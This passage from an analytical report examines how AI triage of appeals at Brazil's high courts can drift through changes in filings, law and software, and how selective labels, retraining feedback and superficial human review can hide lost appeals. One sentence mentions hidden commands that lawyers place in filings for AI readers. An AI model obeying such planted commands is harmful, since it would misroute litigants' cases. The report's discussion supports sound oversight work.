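A program that matches a clerk can still make the result worse, depending on where the court puts it. Suppose one of these clerks now reads only the appeals that System B flags. The program passes on 450 of the 500 deserving appeals, and the clerk recognises 90% of those, or 405. Together they miss 95, while the clerk working alone would have missed 50. Accuracy still rises from 94.75% to 98.8%, because the clerk also removes nearly all the wrong flags. If the program and the clerk tend to miss the same appeals, the loss is smaller.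 If the clerk instead reads what the program has rejected, the two could miss as few as five, but the court would save much less time.

Clerks' mistakes vary more than a program's, as do those of the students who preselect tutelas in Colombia, and the STF needs only one good appeal to list a new theme. So a program with the same error rate as the clerks may be good enough for disputes that matter only to their parties. But for the court to be as likely to find new questions as it is with clerks, the program would need a lower error rate, or people would have to read some of the rejected files.

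## Three ways a sorting system can drift

Researchers measured the error rates in the previous section by testing programs on existing filings. A court may use such a program for years, and over that time its routing can drift, meaning that it fits the law better or worse than it did in the test.

Write x for a filing, y for the route the law requires and f(x) for the route the system chooses. The share of filings that the system misroutes is then

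error = Σ P(x) × P(y ≠ f(x) | x)

The system's error rate is P(x), how common a filing like x is, times the chance that the system routes that filing wrongly, summed over every kind of filing the court receives. Lawyers change P(x) when they file different appeals or word them differently. Legislators and judges change P(y|x), the correct route for a given filing, when they change the law. Engineers and suppliers change f, the system's method of choosing a route, when they alter the software.

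The retired nurse's appeal illustrates a change in the law. In 2019 it raised an open question, but the same text filed in 2024 would have fallen under Theme 1170.

Each kind of drift needs a different check:

| What changed | What would reveal it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The filings | Comparing new filings with the training filings: length, vocabulary, near-copies, share that fits no label | Whether the system misroutes the new filings |
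| The law | Having lawyers record the correct route for a fresh sample under current law | Errors too rare to appear in the sample |
| The software | Running the old and new versions on the same stored filings | Which version is right where they differ |

A computer can do most of the checking for changes in the filings and the software, because neither comparison needs a legal judgement. Only lawyers can detect a change in the correct route, which makes that check the most expensive. But a change in the law usually has a known date, so a court at least knows when to look.

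### When the filings change

A steady total can hide a large change in the mix of cases a court receives. The STJ's total intake has barely moved. Oliveira, Souza and Pimenta (2026), in *Panorama Tribunais Superiores*, count 262,587 new cases in the first half of 2026, about 3% more than half of the 2025 total.

There is good evidence that mass litigation takes up much of the court's time. In December 2025, Justice José Afrânio Vilela, a member of the court's technology committee, described the difficulties caused by the volume of similar cases, according to the STJ's minutes. The minutes of the committee's May 2026 meeting record a long discussion of how to group cases by theme and stop sending identical claims to different judges. This shows that near-identical claims are common, but not that their share is growing.

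The evidence on AI-assisted drafting is more indirect. Precedents invented by chatbots show that some lawyers use AI to write filings, and hidden commands in filings show that some expect AI to read them. The committee's minutes don't estimate how many appeals lawyers draft with AI, so they don't show how much AI has changed what the STJ receives.

If AI makes appeals cheaper to write, the most likely effect on sorting is more weak appeals. System B from the previous section found 450 of 500 deserving appeals with 49% precision. If the court received 10,000 more appeals, all hopeless, and the system wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would still find the 450 deserving ones, but it would flag 1,425 appeals instead of 925, and its precision would fall to 32%. Its recall would still be 90%, but if the judges had time for only 925 files and took them in order of arrival, they would reach about 292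 of the 450. A stricter threshold for flagging would probably lose fewer deserving appeals, but it would still lose some.

New wording can also change a program's accuracy when the claims and the program stay the same. Suppose a program is right about 98% of appeals that follow a familiar template and 80% of the others. If templates make up 80% of filings, it is right 94.4% of the time. If their share falls to half because lawyers now have a chatbot reword each petition, it is right 89% of the time. Accuracy could also rise if a chatbot gives people without lawyers the standard phrases that a word-counting program relies on.

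Tests on other years give some idea of how much wording matters. The random forest in Tinarrage and colleagues' study missed the surge of decisions from 2006 to 2008 because of incidental wording. In the Swiss study, the best score for predicting citation class from the facts fell from 32.2 on cases from 2016 and 2017 to 25.8 on cases from 2018 to 2022. This drop is weak evidence of drift, because the earlier cases had also guided the training and the later score varied by several points between training runs.

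### The summaries that lawyers must now write

The STJ itself is also changing the filings. Its *Emenda Regimental n. 53, de 30 de junho de 2026* (2026), an amendment to the court's internal rules, requires every appeal to the STJ and every petition that starts a case there to include a summary of its facts, legal grounds, requests and statutory provisions, and of the decision it contests. The official justification is that summaries will improve triage.

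A later instruction is more explicit. *STJ regulamenta a exigência de apresentação de resumo estruturado* (Oliveira, Souza and Pimenta, 2026) explains that the summaries are meant to let AI systems sort, classify and group cases automatically. Lawyers will enter them in separate fields of the electronic filing system, with a recommended limit of 3,000 characters each. Every filing has four fields, for the facts, the legal grounds, the requests and the precedents cited, and special appeals have a fifth for relevance. The text must be faithful to the full petition and may not simply refer to it.

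For a program that reads the summary instead of the appeal, this replaces x almost entirely. A program trained on long petitions, many of them scanned, would receive a few thousand clean characters in a fixed order. That should make sorting easier, since it would no longer have to find the appeal in the file or cope with a bad scan. But its old test score would no longer apply, because nobody tested it on summaries. The program would also depend on what the lawyer chose to include. If the summary omits the fact that distinguishes the case from a precedent, the program cannot find it.

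Summaries will become compulsory in stages. The court's Presidency must first issue further orders, with separate ones for filings made directly at the STJ and for those made in lower courts. A 90-day adaptation period follows, after which a lawyer who omits the summary gets ten days to supply it. For some time the court will therefore receive filings with and without summaries, and a program may do much better on one group than the other.

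People who may lawfully file without a lawyer are exempt. This spares them a technical burden, but a tool built around the summaries will have no input in their cases unless the court provides another route. The exemption matters most for habeas corpus petitions.

The requirement may not survive in its present form. Justen (2026) reports that institutions have objected to some of the amendment's new provisions on constitutional grounds. Batista's *O microssistema normativo da relevância da questão federal* sets out the argument against the summaries: only the federal legislature can make procedural law, and a court's internal rules cannot impose new burdens on litigants. Batista thinks the court can defend the summaries as a way of arranging information rather than a new condition of admissibility. Litigants can correct a missing summary, which supports that defence. If the objection succeeded,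 any program that relied on the summaries would lose its main input.

### Law 15.484 and the test of relevance

Until September 2026, an appellant could base a special appeal on the claim that the lower court had misapplied federal law. According to an interview in Correio Braziliense (2026), the appellant must now also show that the question is relevant. Congress added this condition to the constitution in 2022 but left the details to a statute, which it took four years to pass. *A relevância da questão de direito federal infraconstitucional* (Frederico, 2026), a paper by a legislative adviser to the Senate, reproduces the main provisions of that statute, Law 15.484 of 4 August 2026.

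The test closely follows the STF's general repercussion: the question must be economically, politically, socially or legally relevant beyond the parties' interests. The appellant has to argue this in a separate, reasoned section of the appeal, and an appeal without that section is inadmissible. The constitution presumes relevance in five situations, and other statutes may add more:

- criminal prosecutions;
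- actions for official misconduct;
- cases worth more than 500 times the minimum wage, or 810,500 reais at the 2026 wage;
- cases that could bar someone from standing for office;
- appeals against a judgment that contradicts the STJ's dominant case law.

The law took effect on 3 September 2026 and, according to Oliva's *Como advogar nas Cortes Superiores*, covers appeals against judgments published from that day on. An appeal can take months to reach Brasília, so for a while the court will apply both the old and the new rules. A sorting system therefore needs the publication date of the lower court's judgment to determine which conditions an appeal must meet.

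Batista points out that the court's rules require the relevance section even when relevance is presumed, so a criminal appeal without one can fail although its relevance is not in doubt. A program that had learned to pass all criminal appeals on relevance would miss this defect.

Only a panel or larger body of judges can hold that a question is irrelevant, and two-thirds of its members must agree (seven judges in one of the court's ten-member sections). Legal scholars disagree about how much freedom this leaves the court. *Novo filtro limita recursos ao STJ e exigirá demonstração de relevância* (Rechmann, 2026) quotes the constitutional lawyer Hector Vieira as saying that the court will not be choosing its cases, because it must respect the presumptions, reach the two-thirds vote and give reasons. Fábio Tavares Sobreira, also a constitutional lawyer, thinks the court will make a much broader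 value judgement than before. The safeguards do make refusal harder, as Vieira argues, but they do not define "relevant", so the correct route for many appeals outside the presumed cases will be uncertain until the court has decided a good number of them.

### What the President can decide alone

Many appeals may end before any such vote. Batista, using figures for the first half of 2026, expects the Presidency's screening staff to do the first check on the new section because there are so many cases. The president is allowed to check whether the section is there, but not to reject the question as irrelevant.

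This line between form and substance is hard to draw because the law requires the section to be "reasoned" as well as separate. Suppose a tenant's appeal contains two sentences stating that the question affects millions of leases. A language model would mark the section as present, but the same model might mark it as inadequate if prompted to assess the reasoning. One person could then end an appeal that seven judges might not have refused.

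According to Batista, the Presidency can also stop an appeal at this stage if the court has already rejected the same question as irrelevant or has already taken up an identical dispute. Both grounds require matching the appeal to a listed question, which VICTOR does at the STF. A wrong match to a rejected question would end the appeal without a two-thirds vote on the question it raised.

Rule Amendment 53 also lets the president handle challenges to these refusals. If even one member of the section objects during the online session, the court discards the president's vote and sends the challenge to another judge. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on a judge noticing something wrong with a case that the president has presented as hopeless. The amendment also allows the president to delegate screening to the vice-president and the heads of the sections. Differences between their practices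 could then look like differences between the appeals in the court's records.

### Which old labels the changes make unreliable

Past refusals will stay reliable as training data for longer than past admissions. If the STJ refused an appeal in 2024 because it was late or sought to reopen the evidence, it would still refuse the same appeal today. But an appeal that the court admitted in 2024 could now fail for lack of relevance. A program trained on both would still identify many hopeless appeals, but it would let through too many of the others.

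Some labels are more clearly out of date:

- **Admissible.** For appeals under the new law, this label records only that the appeal met the older conditions. None of the old appeals had to contain a section on relevance, so they offer no examples of a good or bad one.
- **Suitable for a precedent.** The STJ used to set binding precedents mainly through "repetitive" appeals, a procedure for questions that many identical appeals raise. Under the new law a question can matter beyond the parties even if only one appeal raises it. A program trained on the old selections would tend to favour frequent questions and miss important rare ones.
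- **Section or panel.** Rule Amendment 53 moved some cases from the sections to the smaller panels, including habeas corpus petitions against acts of government ministers. These are not appeals, but they pass through the same intake. A program that learned the old assignment would send them all to the wrong place. This is also the easiest error to fix, with one line of ordinary code.

According to Batista, a further rule amendment, number 55, turns the court's repetitive themes into relevance themes and keeps their numbers unless the court decides otherwise. A label such as "Theme 1,000" should therefore still refer to the same question in most cases. Batista appears to cite the amendment by its draft number, 138.

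Some correct answers will keep changing without any new statute. The government usually raises the minimum wage each January, so if the court applies the current wage, an instruction written in 2026 that gives the figure as 810,500 reais would be out of date within months. The presumption for judgments that contradict the STJ's dominant case law will cover different judgments whenever that case law changes. Offices that wrote their own admissibility prompts for STJ Logos before September need to revise them, along with any copies other offices have made.

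New labels will take time to collect and may be hard to interpret. Batista describes a preliminary vote on whether the question falls within the STJ's powers. If an absolute majority decides that it does not, the effects are the same as those of a finding of irrelevance. In a ten-member section, that decision would take six votes, while a finding of irrelevance would take seven. An appeal can therefore fail because one person found a defect of form, six judges found that the question was outside the court's powers, or seven found it irrelevant. If the court's database records all three as "refused", a program trained on it will learn a mixture of three legal tests.

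Frederico also sees a difficulty in the law itself, because the qualities that make an appeal worth hearing do not always make its question suitable for a binding precedent, and the presumed cases are very broad. A criminal appeal may deserve a hearing because of what is at stake for the defendant, even if the decision affects no one else. The court's rules partly address this by letting the court decide a relevant appeal for the parties alone, without setting a precedent. But a sorting system then needs separate labels for "hear this appeal" and "use this appeal to set a precedent", because a single label for importance would confuse the two.

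### A theme that loses a fifth of its cases

A smaller legal change can do as much damage to routing as a new statute. Suppose the STF has decided, in a numbered theme, that states need not pay retired teachers a bonus that serving teachers receive. Each month 300 appeals raise this question, and a classifier correctly matches all of them to the theme. In March the court holds that the theme does not cover teachers who retired before a certain reform. These teachers file 60 of the 300 monthly appeals, and a judge must now consider their question separately.

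The only change is in the importance of a date that the appeals already contained. The classifier, trained before March, still matches all 300 to the theme.

| | Before the ruling | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals matched to the theme each month | 300 | 300 |
| Correct matches | 300 | 240 |
| Wrong matches | 0 | 60 |
| Precision for the theme | 100% | 80% |
| Score on the old test set | 100% | 100% |

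If nobody corrects the matches, 720 teachers a year will get a standard refusal based on a precedent that does not apply to them. The old test set cannot reveal this error. Suppose it contains 500 appeals under the theme, about 100 of them from teachers who retired before the reform. Staff tagged those 100 correctly under the law of the time, and the program still gives the same answers, so the test counts them as right. If a lawyer updated the 100 tags, the score for the theme would fall to 80%.

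An overall accuracy figure would not help much either, even with up-to-date labels. If the court receives 5,000 appeals a month, 60 new errors lower the system's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, which someone could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

Retraining the program on recent cases can be a slow remedy. Suppose that three months after the ruling, engineers retrain it on the last 24 months of appeals, and that staff have tagged every new appeal correctly. The training data will then contain 1,260 appeals from early retirees with the old tag and 180 with the new one. A program that learns the more common tag will keep applying the old rule. The two tags would not be equally common in the last 24 months of appeals until a year after the ruling. The engineers would do better to correct or remove the old tags, and to send every appeal from an early retiree to a clerk until they have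 done so.

With a language model, someone could add the exception to the prompt on the day of the ruling. This is an advantage over a classifier, provided the person who reads the ruling knows which prompts mention the theme.

The example assumes a perfect classifier to keep the arithmetic simple. If the classifier matched only 90% of the appeals in each group, it would misroute 54 early retirees a month instead of 60. The other six would get a separate reading only because the classifier had missed them.

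### When the software changes

The STJ has been working on its tool for grouping similar cases since at least November 2025, when its technology committee heard about grouping as one of several future AI projects. On 3 December the court's AI unit explained the existing tool's limits to the committee and presented the principles of a new model. According to the minutes, the new model will sort more precisely and better suit the needs of judges' offices. The minutes do not list the existing tool's limits, so it is unclear whether the tool missed similar cases, grouped different ones together or was just slow.

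In January 2026 the court expanded the material it extracts information from to include decisions by single judges. According to the STJ minutes, the planned collection contains about 30 million documents and is meant to improve automatic suggestions for analysing and grouping cases.

A larger document collection can change the output even if the model stays the same. The court has not explained how its tool works, but suppose it shows a clerk the ten documents most similar to an appeal. An earlier appeal with the same unusual fact ranks eighth. After the court adds millions of single-judge decisions, many of them in standard wording, seven of the new documents rank higher, and the useful match drops to fifteenth, where the clerk no longer sees it. In another case, the larger collection might supply a match that was missing. Only a comparison on real cases would show which happens more often.

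Other changes took place around the same time. In December, according to the STJ, the AI unit told the committee that the court had to move one of its core systems because maintenance for it had ended, and warned of temporary instability. A database migration was slowing searches for case law in January, and the search tool was working but still slow in March, according to the STJ's minutes. Slow searches could lead to drift if a search times out and a language model receives fewer precedents, because its answer may then change. The appeal's file would not show why.

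In May the committee was still discussing the need to automate grouping by theme, which suggests that the new model was not yet doing this. In August it learned that the court had begun adapting its systems to the new internal rules, with staff from judges' offices involved from the design stage. It also approved buying a repository to manage versions of the court's own software, according to the STJ minutes. The repository could be useful because engineers can only compare two versions if they have kept the old one.

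The minutes of these seven meetings, from November 2025 to August 2026, do not mention any test comparing how cases were grouped before and after a change. They contain no accuracy figure for the old tool, no target for the new one and no count of cases that the two would group differently. The minutes are short summaries, and the engineers may well have run tests that they leave out. In January the committee's chair, Justice Paulo Sérgio Domingues, asked for a regular way to tell staff about technological changes. Such notices would help staff know when to be careful, but staff would still need a test to know what to look for.

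A new version can be better on average and still harm particular litigants. Suppose an old model sorts 10,000 appeals into two routes with 90% accuracy (1,000 errors), and its replacement is 94% accurate (600 errors). If the old model also made all 600 of those errors, the new model changes 400 routes, all for the better. But if the two models make entirely different errors, the new one changes 1,600 routes and misroutes 600 appeals that the old one got right. The accuracy figures are the same in both situations, so the court has to compare the models case by case to tell which has occurred.

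At the STJ, the filings, the law and the software are all changing within about a year, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose a system marked 60% of appeals for refusal in August and 70% in December. If the court runs the December version on the stored August appeals and 63% are marked for refusal, the software accounts for three points of the rise and the change in filings for the other seven. Running the August version on the December appeals might split the rise somewhat differently, because the two changes can interact. Neither run measures how the law has changed the correct answers. The share marked for refusal depends only on the mix of appeals, P(x), and the software, f, so if the law changes and nobody updates the software, that share can stay at 60% while more of the refusals become wrong.

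## Why a change in routing can go unnoticed

A court usually discovers that its software has misrouted an appeal when a judge reads the file. But in a court that relies on software for sorting, most of the files that judges read closely are ones the software sent them. Sorting could therefore get worse without anybody at the court noticing. The argument runs:

1. The court learns the correct route mainly for appeals that get full review.
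2. Appeals that the system screens out rarely get full review.
3. Wrongly screening out an appeal therefore leaves little trace.
4. The figures that courts usually watch, such as backlog, speed and average accuracy, can improve while these errors increase.
5. So a court can lose many more deserving appeals than before and see nothing wrong.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, since a court that fully reviewed every appeal would not need to sort them. The third and fourth depend on the numbers and on whether staff or litigants reveal the errors.

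### An update that loses a hundred appeals

System B, from the earlier example, flags 90% of the 500 deserving appeals among 10,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Suppose a software update lowers its recall to 70% and changes nothing else. New filings or new law could have the same effect. A different update might lower recall by the same amount but also cut the wrong-flag rate from 5% to 3%.

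| | Before | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserving appeals wrongly screened out | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Appeals sent to full review | 925 | 825 | 635 |
| Share routed away from full review | 90.75% | 91.75% | 93.65% |
| Precision | 49% | 42% | 55% |
| Accuracy | 94.75% | 93.75% | 95.65% |

The first update triples the number of wrongly screened-out appeals but raises the share routed away from full review by only one percentage point. Judges have 100 fewer files to read, so the backlog shrinks a little faster.

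The one visible sign of trouble is that precision falls from 49% to 42%, so judges might notice that a smaller share of the files they open deserves full review. But the same thing would happen if the software stayed the same and the appeals got weaker. If only 382 of the 10,000 appeals deserved full review, the old version would also send judges about 825 files, and about 42% of them would deserve it. The court can't tell which change has occurred from the files its judges read. If it expects chatbots to bring in more weak appeals, it could attribute the drop to them rather than to the software.

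The second update doesn't leave even that sign. Judges get fewer files, a larger share of them are worth reading, and accuracy rises by almost a point. The court would probably consider the update a success, even though the update loses the same 150 appeals.

A fall in recall does less damage to the law than to litigants. If recall falls from 90% to 70%, the chance of missing a new question that only one appeal raises goes from 10% to 30%. If three appeals raise the question and the system misses each independently, the chance of missing all three rises from 0.1% to 2.7%, so the question will very likely still reach a judge. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because appeals on the same question often share wording and a program may well miss them together.

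Evaluations of court software tend to measure speed because it is the easiest thing to measure. Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes (2026), in *IA e Produtividade Judicial*, studied MIDAS, a program in a state court office in Fortaleza, Brazil. It groups similar judges' decisions so that staff can prepare the resulting summonses and notices in batches. Over about six weeks in 2025, employees with the program produced about ten more documents a day (37%) than a comparison group. The researchers randomly assigned decisions to the two groups, but not employees. They acknowledge that their data cannot show whether quality changed. They also argue that a grouping error in this office wastes time but does not affect anybody's rights. That is plausible for paperwork prepared after a ruling, but it would not hold for a program that groups appeals before judges rule on them.

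A larger experiment, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), did try to measure quality. It randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with targeted training, the assistant with general training, or general training alone. At the median district's level of exposure to the first group, the increase in resolved cases was 6.3% a year. Appeal rates fell slightly, and the writing in judgments seemed, if anything, a little better. This is good evidence for a tool that helps with research and drafting. But appeal rates are a much weaker check on sorting at a high court, where a litigant whose appeal fails may have no other court to go to.

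### Selective labels

Researchers call the underlying difficulty selective labels, where the correct answer becomes known only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant comes back for trial only if a judge releases him. The defendants whose outcomes are known are not a random sample, so a program's score on them may be a poor guide to its performance on the others.

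A child-protection hotline is a closer parallel to a high court, because staff there decide which reports to screen in. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulates programs that can learn outcomes only for the reports screened in. Every method that used outcomes did worse than when it had them for all reports. A program that learned only to predict the staff's decisions did not do worse, because those decisions are always recorded. VICTOR's labels are also decisions rather than outcomes, so missing outcomes would not have lowered its score.

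Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites research showing that a program's measured performance can be badly off when researchers evaluate it only on patients with a confirmed result. The same would happen to a court that estimated recall from the errors it knew about. Suppose that challenges by litigants rescue one in 25 of the deserving appeals the system screens out. Before the first update, the court knows of 450 deserving appeals that the system flagged and two that it missed. Afterwards, it knows of 350 that the system flagged and six that it missed. The court's estimate of recall falls only from 99.6% to 98.3%, while true recall falls from 90% to 70%.

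If the court knew only about the files its judges had read, it could say almost nothing about recall. Before the update, 450 of the 925 flagged appeals were deserving. Recall could then be anywhere from under 5%, if all of the other 9,075 appeals were deserving, to 100%, if none were. *Hidden Tails* (2026) makes the general point that selective observation leaves a range of risks compatible with the known outcomes. General experience of appeals rules out the extremes here, but it is too vague to distinguish 90% recall from 70%.

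Statisticians can sometimes correct for missing outcomes by giving more weight to the rare cases that got through. If judges read one in ten appeals of a certain kind, each of those can stand for ten. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases which people always screen out never enter the labelled data, so this method has nothing to weight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses another complication, which is that the person selecting cases may have information that the software lacks. If a clerk pulls out an appeal because a lawyer telephoned about it, that appeal may not be typical of the others in the pile.

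A court can have people read a sample of screened-out appeals to find out whether they deserved full review, a legal judgement that a lawyer can still make from the file. Researchers who study bail lack this advantage, because nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### When routed cases become training labels

The errors can also get into the next version of the software. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a program's predictions influence decisions, and those decisions then affect the data used to train or validate the program. The effects may become visible only after the program has been in use for some time.

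When a court wrongly refuses an appeal, the record looks complete because it is marked "refused", just like a correct refusal. In lending, by contrast, a rejected applicant leaves a gap in the data because there is no repayment to record. If engineers train the program on such court records, it learns its own mistakes as correct answers, and if they also test it on them, those mistakes are scored as correct when it repeats them.

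Suppose 200 deserving appeals a year share an unusual phrase, and a program flags 45% of them. Judges review those 90, and staff let the other 110 refusals stand. Engineers then retrain the program on the year's records. If it learns the more common result for appeals with that phrase, it will now refuse all 200, and the following year's records will contain no counterexamples. If it had first flagged 55%, the same retraining would have led it to flag them all. Real programs weigh many features, so the change would rarely be this abrupt, but a small difference in early routing can still grow with each round of retraining.

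Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove a stronger result for programs that retrain only on accepted cases: a single round can leave the program as far from the right one as the range of possible programs allows. In a version of their simple example adapted to appeals, every appeal deserves full review, 90% have old-fashioned wording and 10% modern wording, and the program slightly favors the modern wording. Only the modern appeals reach a judge, and all of them prove deserving, so retraining strengthens the preference as far as possible. Retraining on outcomes for every appeal would have taught the program to ignore the wording.

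This is a worst case, and Valdrighi and colleagues propose a way to guard against it by training the program on roughly the worst possibility within a plausible range for the missing outcomes. In a lending simulation, this method did nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known. To use it, a court would need a believable range for how many screened-out appeals deserve review, and someone would have to read some of those appeals to estimate that range.

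Earlier results can influence a language model's decisions without retraining if a search program supplies it with similar past cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this by giving the model DeepSeek the same past cases marked either "approve" or "deny". On 65 borderline public-policy cases, the "approve" marks raised its approval rate by 11.5 percentage points compared with the "deny" marks (uncertainty range 2.2 to 20.9). On 44 cases that it always denied when shown no past cases, the marks made practically no difference.

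These were not appeals, and the range is wide. But the pattern is plausible for a court, because past results would matter most where the law leaves room for doubt. If a tool retrieves earlier mistaken refusals, it could become more likely to suggest refusing the next borderline appeal. The STJ's planned collection of 30 million documents will include decisions by single judges, which is one way old refusals could influence new suggestions.

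### If a person reviews every suggestion

Courts commonly reply that the software only suggests and a person decides. If that person catches the extra 100 errors, the update does no harm.

The best evidence on how judges treat such suggestions comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and recommends for or against cash bail. Judges saw the recommendation in 948 cases, chosen at random, and decided another 943 without it. Their decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 69.9% of the time when they did not. Seeing it therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), and did not measurably improve their decisions.

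Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this trial along with other research on risk scores in criminal justice, most of it from the United States. They find modest effects, frequent overrides and no sign that judges over-rely on the tools. In one study, the influence of the recommendations declined over time. The review gives 70% as the rate at which judges in the trial followed recommendations they had seen, but this appears to be the rate for cases where they hadn't seen them.

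Survey experiments have produced more mixed results. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, asked 1,019 Americans with experience in those fields to predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them advice and let them revise their predictions. Fewer than 3% were judges. In 79% of responses, respondents gave the advice less than half the weight in their final forecast. Even so, they gave 6% more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from an experienced judge.

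People seem to be better at catching an AI's mistake if they judge the case before seeing its assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 150 members of the public judged three criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system, which was wrong about the third. In that case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the AI's assessment first. But after those who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their judgement, only 43.2% of them were right. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first made people more accurate.

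Only 25 of the 150 people confirmed the AI's wrong assessment, but most final answers were still wrong because many people moved from the AI's answer only as far as "medium". A court counting overrides would have recorded a rate of 83% on that case and concluded that people were resisting the error.

How far any of this applies to sorting is uncertain. A bail judge has a defendant to consider and often has a view of the case before looking at a score, while a clerk checking suggested refusals may see the label first and has many files to get through. The AI in Agudo and colleagues' experiment was wrong in one case out of three. A clerk checking System B's suggested refusals would come across a mistake about once in 180 files before the update and once in 60 after it, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also note that workload affects how people respond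 to decision aids, and the courts that sort with AI are overloaded.

A court also cannot tell from its override rate whether staff checks are working. The table below compares careful staff using the old version of System B with staff who, after the first update, catch only a third of its mistakes. The comparison assumes that staff never override a correct suggestion.

| | Careful staff, old version | Less careful staff, new version |
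|---|---|---|
| Suggestions to screen out | 9,075 | 9,175 |
| Wrong suggestions | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong suggestions that staff override | 50 | 50 |
| Override rate | 0.55% | 0.54% |
| Deserving appeals lost | 0 | 100 |

The override rates are nearly the same in both cases, but the court loses no deserving appeals in one and 100 in the other. A low override rate can result from a good system or from staff who have stopped reading the appeals.

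Agudo and colleagues mention a real example that doesn't prove inattention, though people often take it as proof. Officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a program that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may be careless, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the first covers all ratings and the second only the high ones. A prisoner can also be a higher risk than most and still not reoffend.

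### If litigants complain

People whose appeals fail might also notice, and they have a strong motive to complain. Complaints sometimes work. According to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations and misstated case outcomes. Those errors were in the text of the rulings. But when software matches an appeal to the wrong precedent, the refusal may quote that precedent accurately, and the litigant has to work out that it doesn't fit her case.

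When a Brazilian court blocks an appeal, the appellant receives a ruling that she can contest, though sometimes only in that same court. A tutela claimant whose case the Colombian court does not select for review receives no reasons and cannot appeal.

Tutela claimants and prisoners who file their own habeas corpus petitions may have no lawyer to read a refusal and judge whether it is worth challenging. They are also the least likely to notice a subtle mismatch between their case and a precedent.

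Even if litigants complain freely, their complaints may not reveal the change. Suppose 30% of people contest the result when System B screens out their appeals, whether or not they have a good case, and a panel of judges corrects every error it sees. Before the first update, the panel hears about 2,720 challenges and upholds 99.4% of the refusals. After it, the panel hears about 2,750 and upholds 98.4%. Both rates look excellent, but the number of deserving appeals that end without a challenge has risen from 35 to 105. The STJ's published rate of 98.47% is close to the second figure. That is no reason to think the STJ loses 30% of its deserving appeals, but the published rate doesn't rule it out.

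A single litigant sees only one result. Public defenders, large law firms, banks and the government's own lawyers see hundreds, so they are better placed to notice when a type of appeal stops reaching a judge. They would still have to work out whether the software or the court's view of the law had changed. A bank or government that usually defends against appeals would have little reason to object if more appeals failed.

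Telling litigants about the software might not prompt many more objections. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People considered a decision by an algorithm alone less fair than one by a human. Even minimal human review of the algorithm's recommendation closed this gap, completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The results suggest that a judge's signature can reassure people even when the judge has checked little, though someone who has just lost a pension may be harder to satisfy than a participant in an experiment.

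### Is there a documented case?

Neither the published accounts of VICTOR, PretorIA and STJ Logos nor the minutes of the STJ's technology committee document a case of AI silently changing a high court's routing. The concern therefore rests on arithmetic and on evidence from other fields, such as bail, lending and medicine.

In the closest documented failure, a random forest missed a surge of relevant rulings in Tinarrage and colleagues' research on past STF decisions, though no appeal depended on the result.

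The lack of any reported change in routing is strong evidence that none has happened only if outsiders would probably have learned of one. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that such a change has already happened at one of these courts. If outsiders would learn of a change 80% of the time, the lack of a report should lower that estimate to about 17%. If they would learn of it 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 49%. The second assumption seems closer to the truth, because these courts have not published a comparison of how two versions of their software route the same appeals, or a legal review of screened-out appeals from before and after a change.

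None of this is evidence that a change in routing has gone unnoticed. The courts may have tested their updates carefully without publishing the results, or staff may have caught the errors. A court that keeps its files can check for missed errors by having lawyers read some of the appeals it screened out. If no such check were possible, a sceptic would have a serious objection, because anyone who expects errors to leave no trace can explain away every absence of evidence.

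## What court AI rules require of sorting systems

A court can look for wrongly screened-out appeals by having lawyers reread a sample, but an overloaded court may not spare the time unless a rule requires it. Brazil and the European Union both have binding rules on AI in courts, although the EU's main rules for courts do not apply until December 2027. Under both sets of rules, a court has light duties for software that prepares work for a judge and much heavier ones for software that takes part in judging. Sorting software can fall into either category, depending on whether the label it gives an appeal only identifies the subject or also determines which standard refusal the appeal receives.

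### How Brazil rates sorting software

The main Brazilian rule is the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), which covers classifiers as well as language models. It took effect 120 days after publication, and courts had until about March 2026 to bring older systems into line. The court that builds or buys a system rates its risk as low or high (article 9), using a list of purposes in the annex. Four entries matter most for sorting:

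- **BR1, low risk:** extracting information from files to classify and group cases, provided a person supervises.
- **BR2, low risk:** finding relevant precedents of the kind that bind other courts, provided the software does not replace human assessment of the case.
- **BR5, low risk:** preparing for another task that is itself high risk.
- **AR4, high risk:** forming conclusive judgments about how the law or a precedent applies to a specific set of facts.

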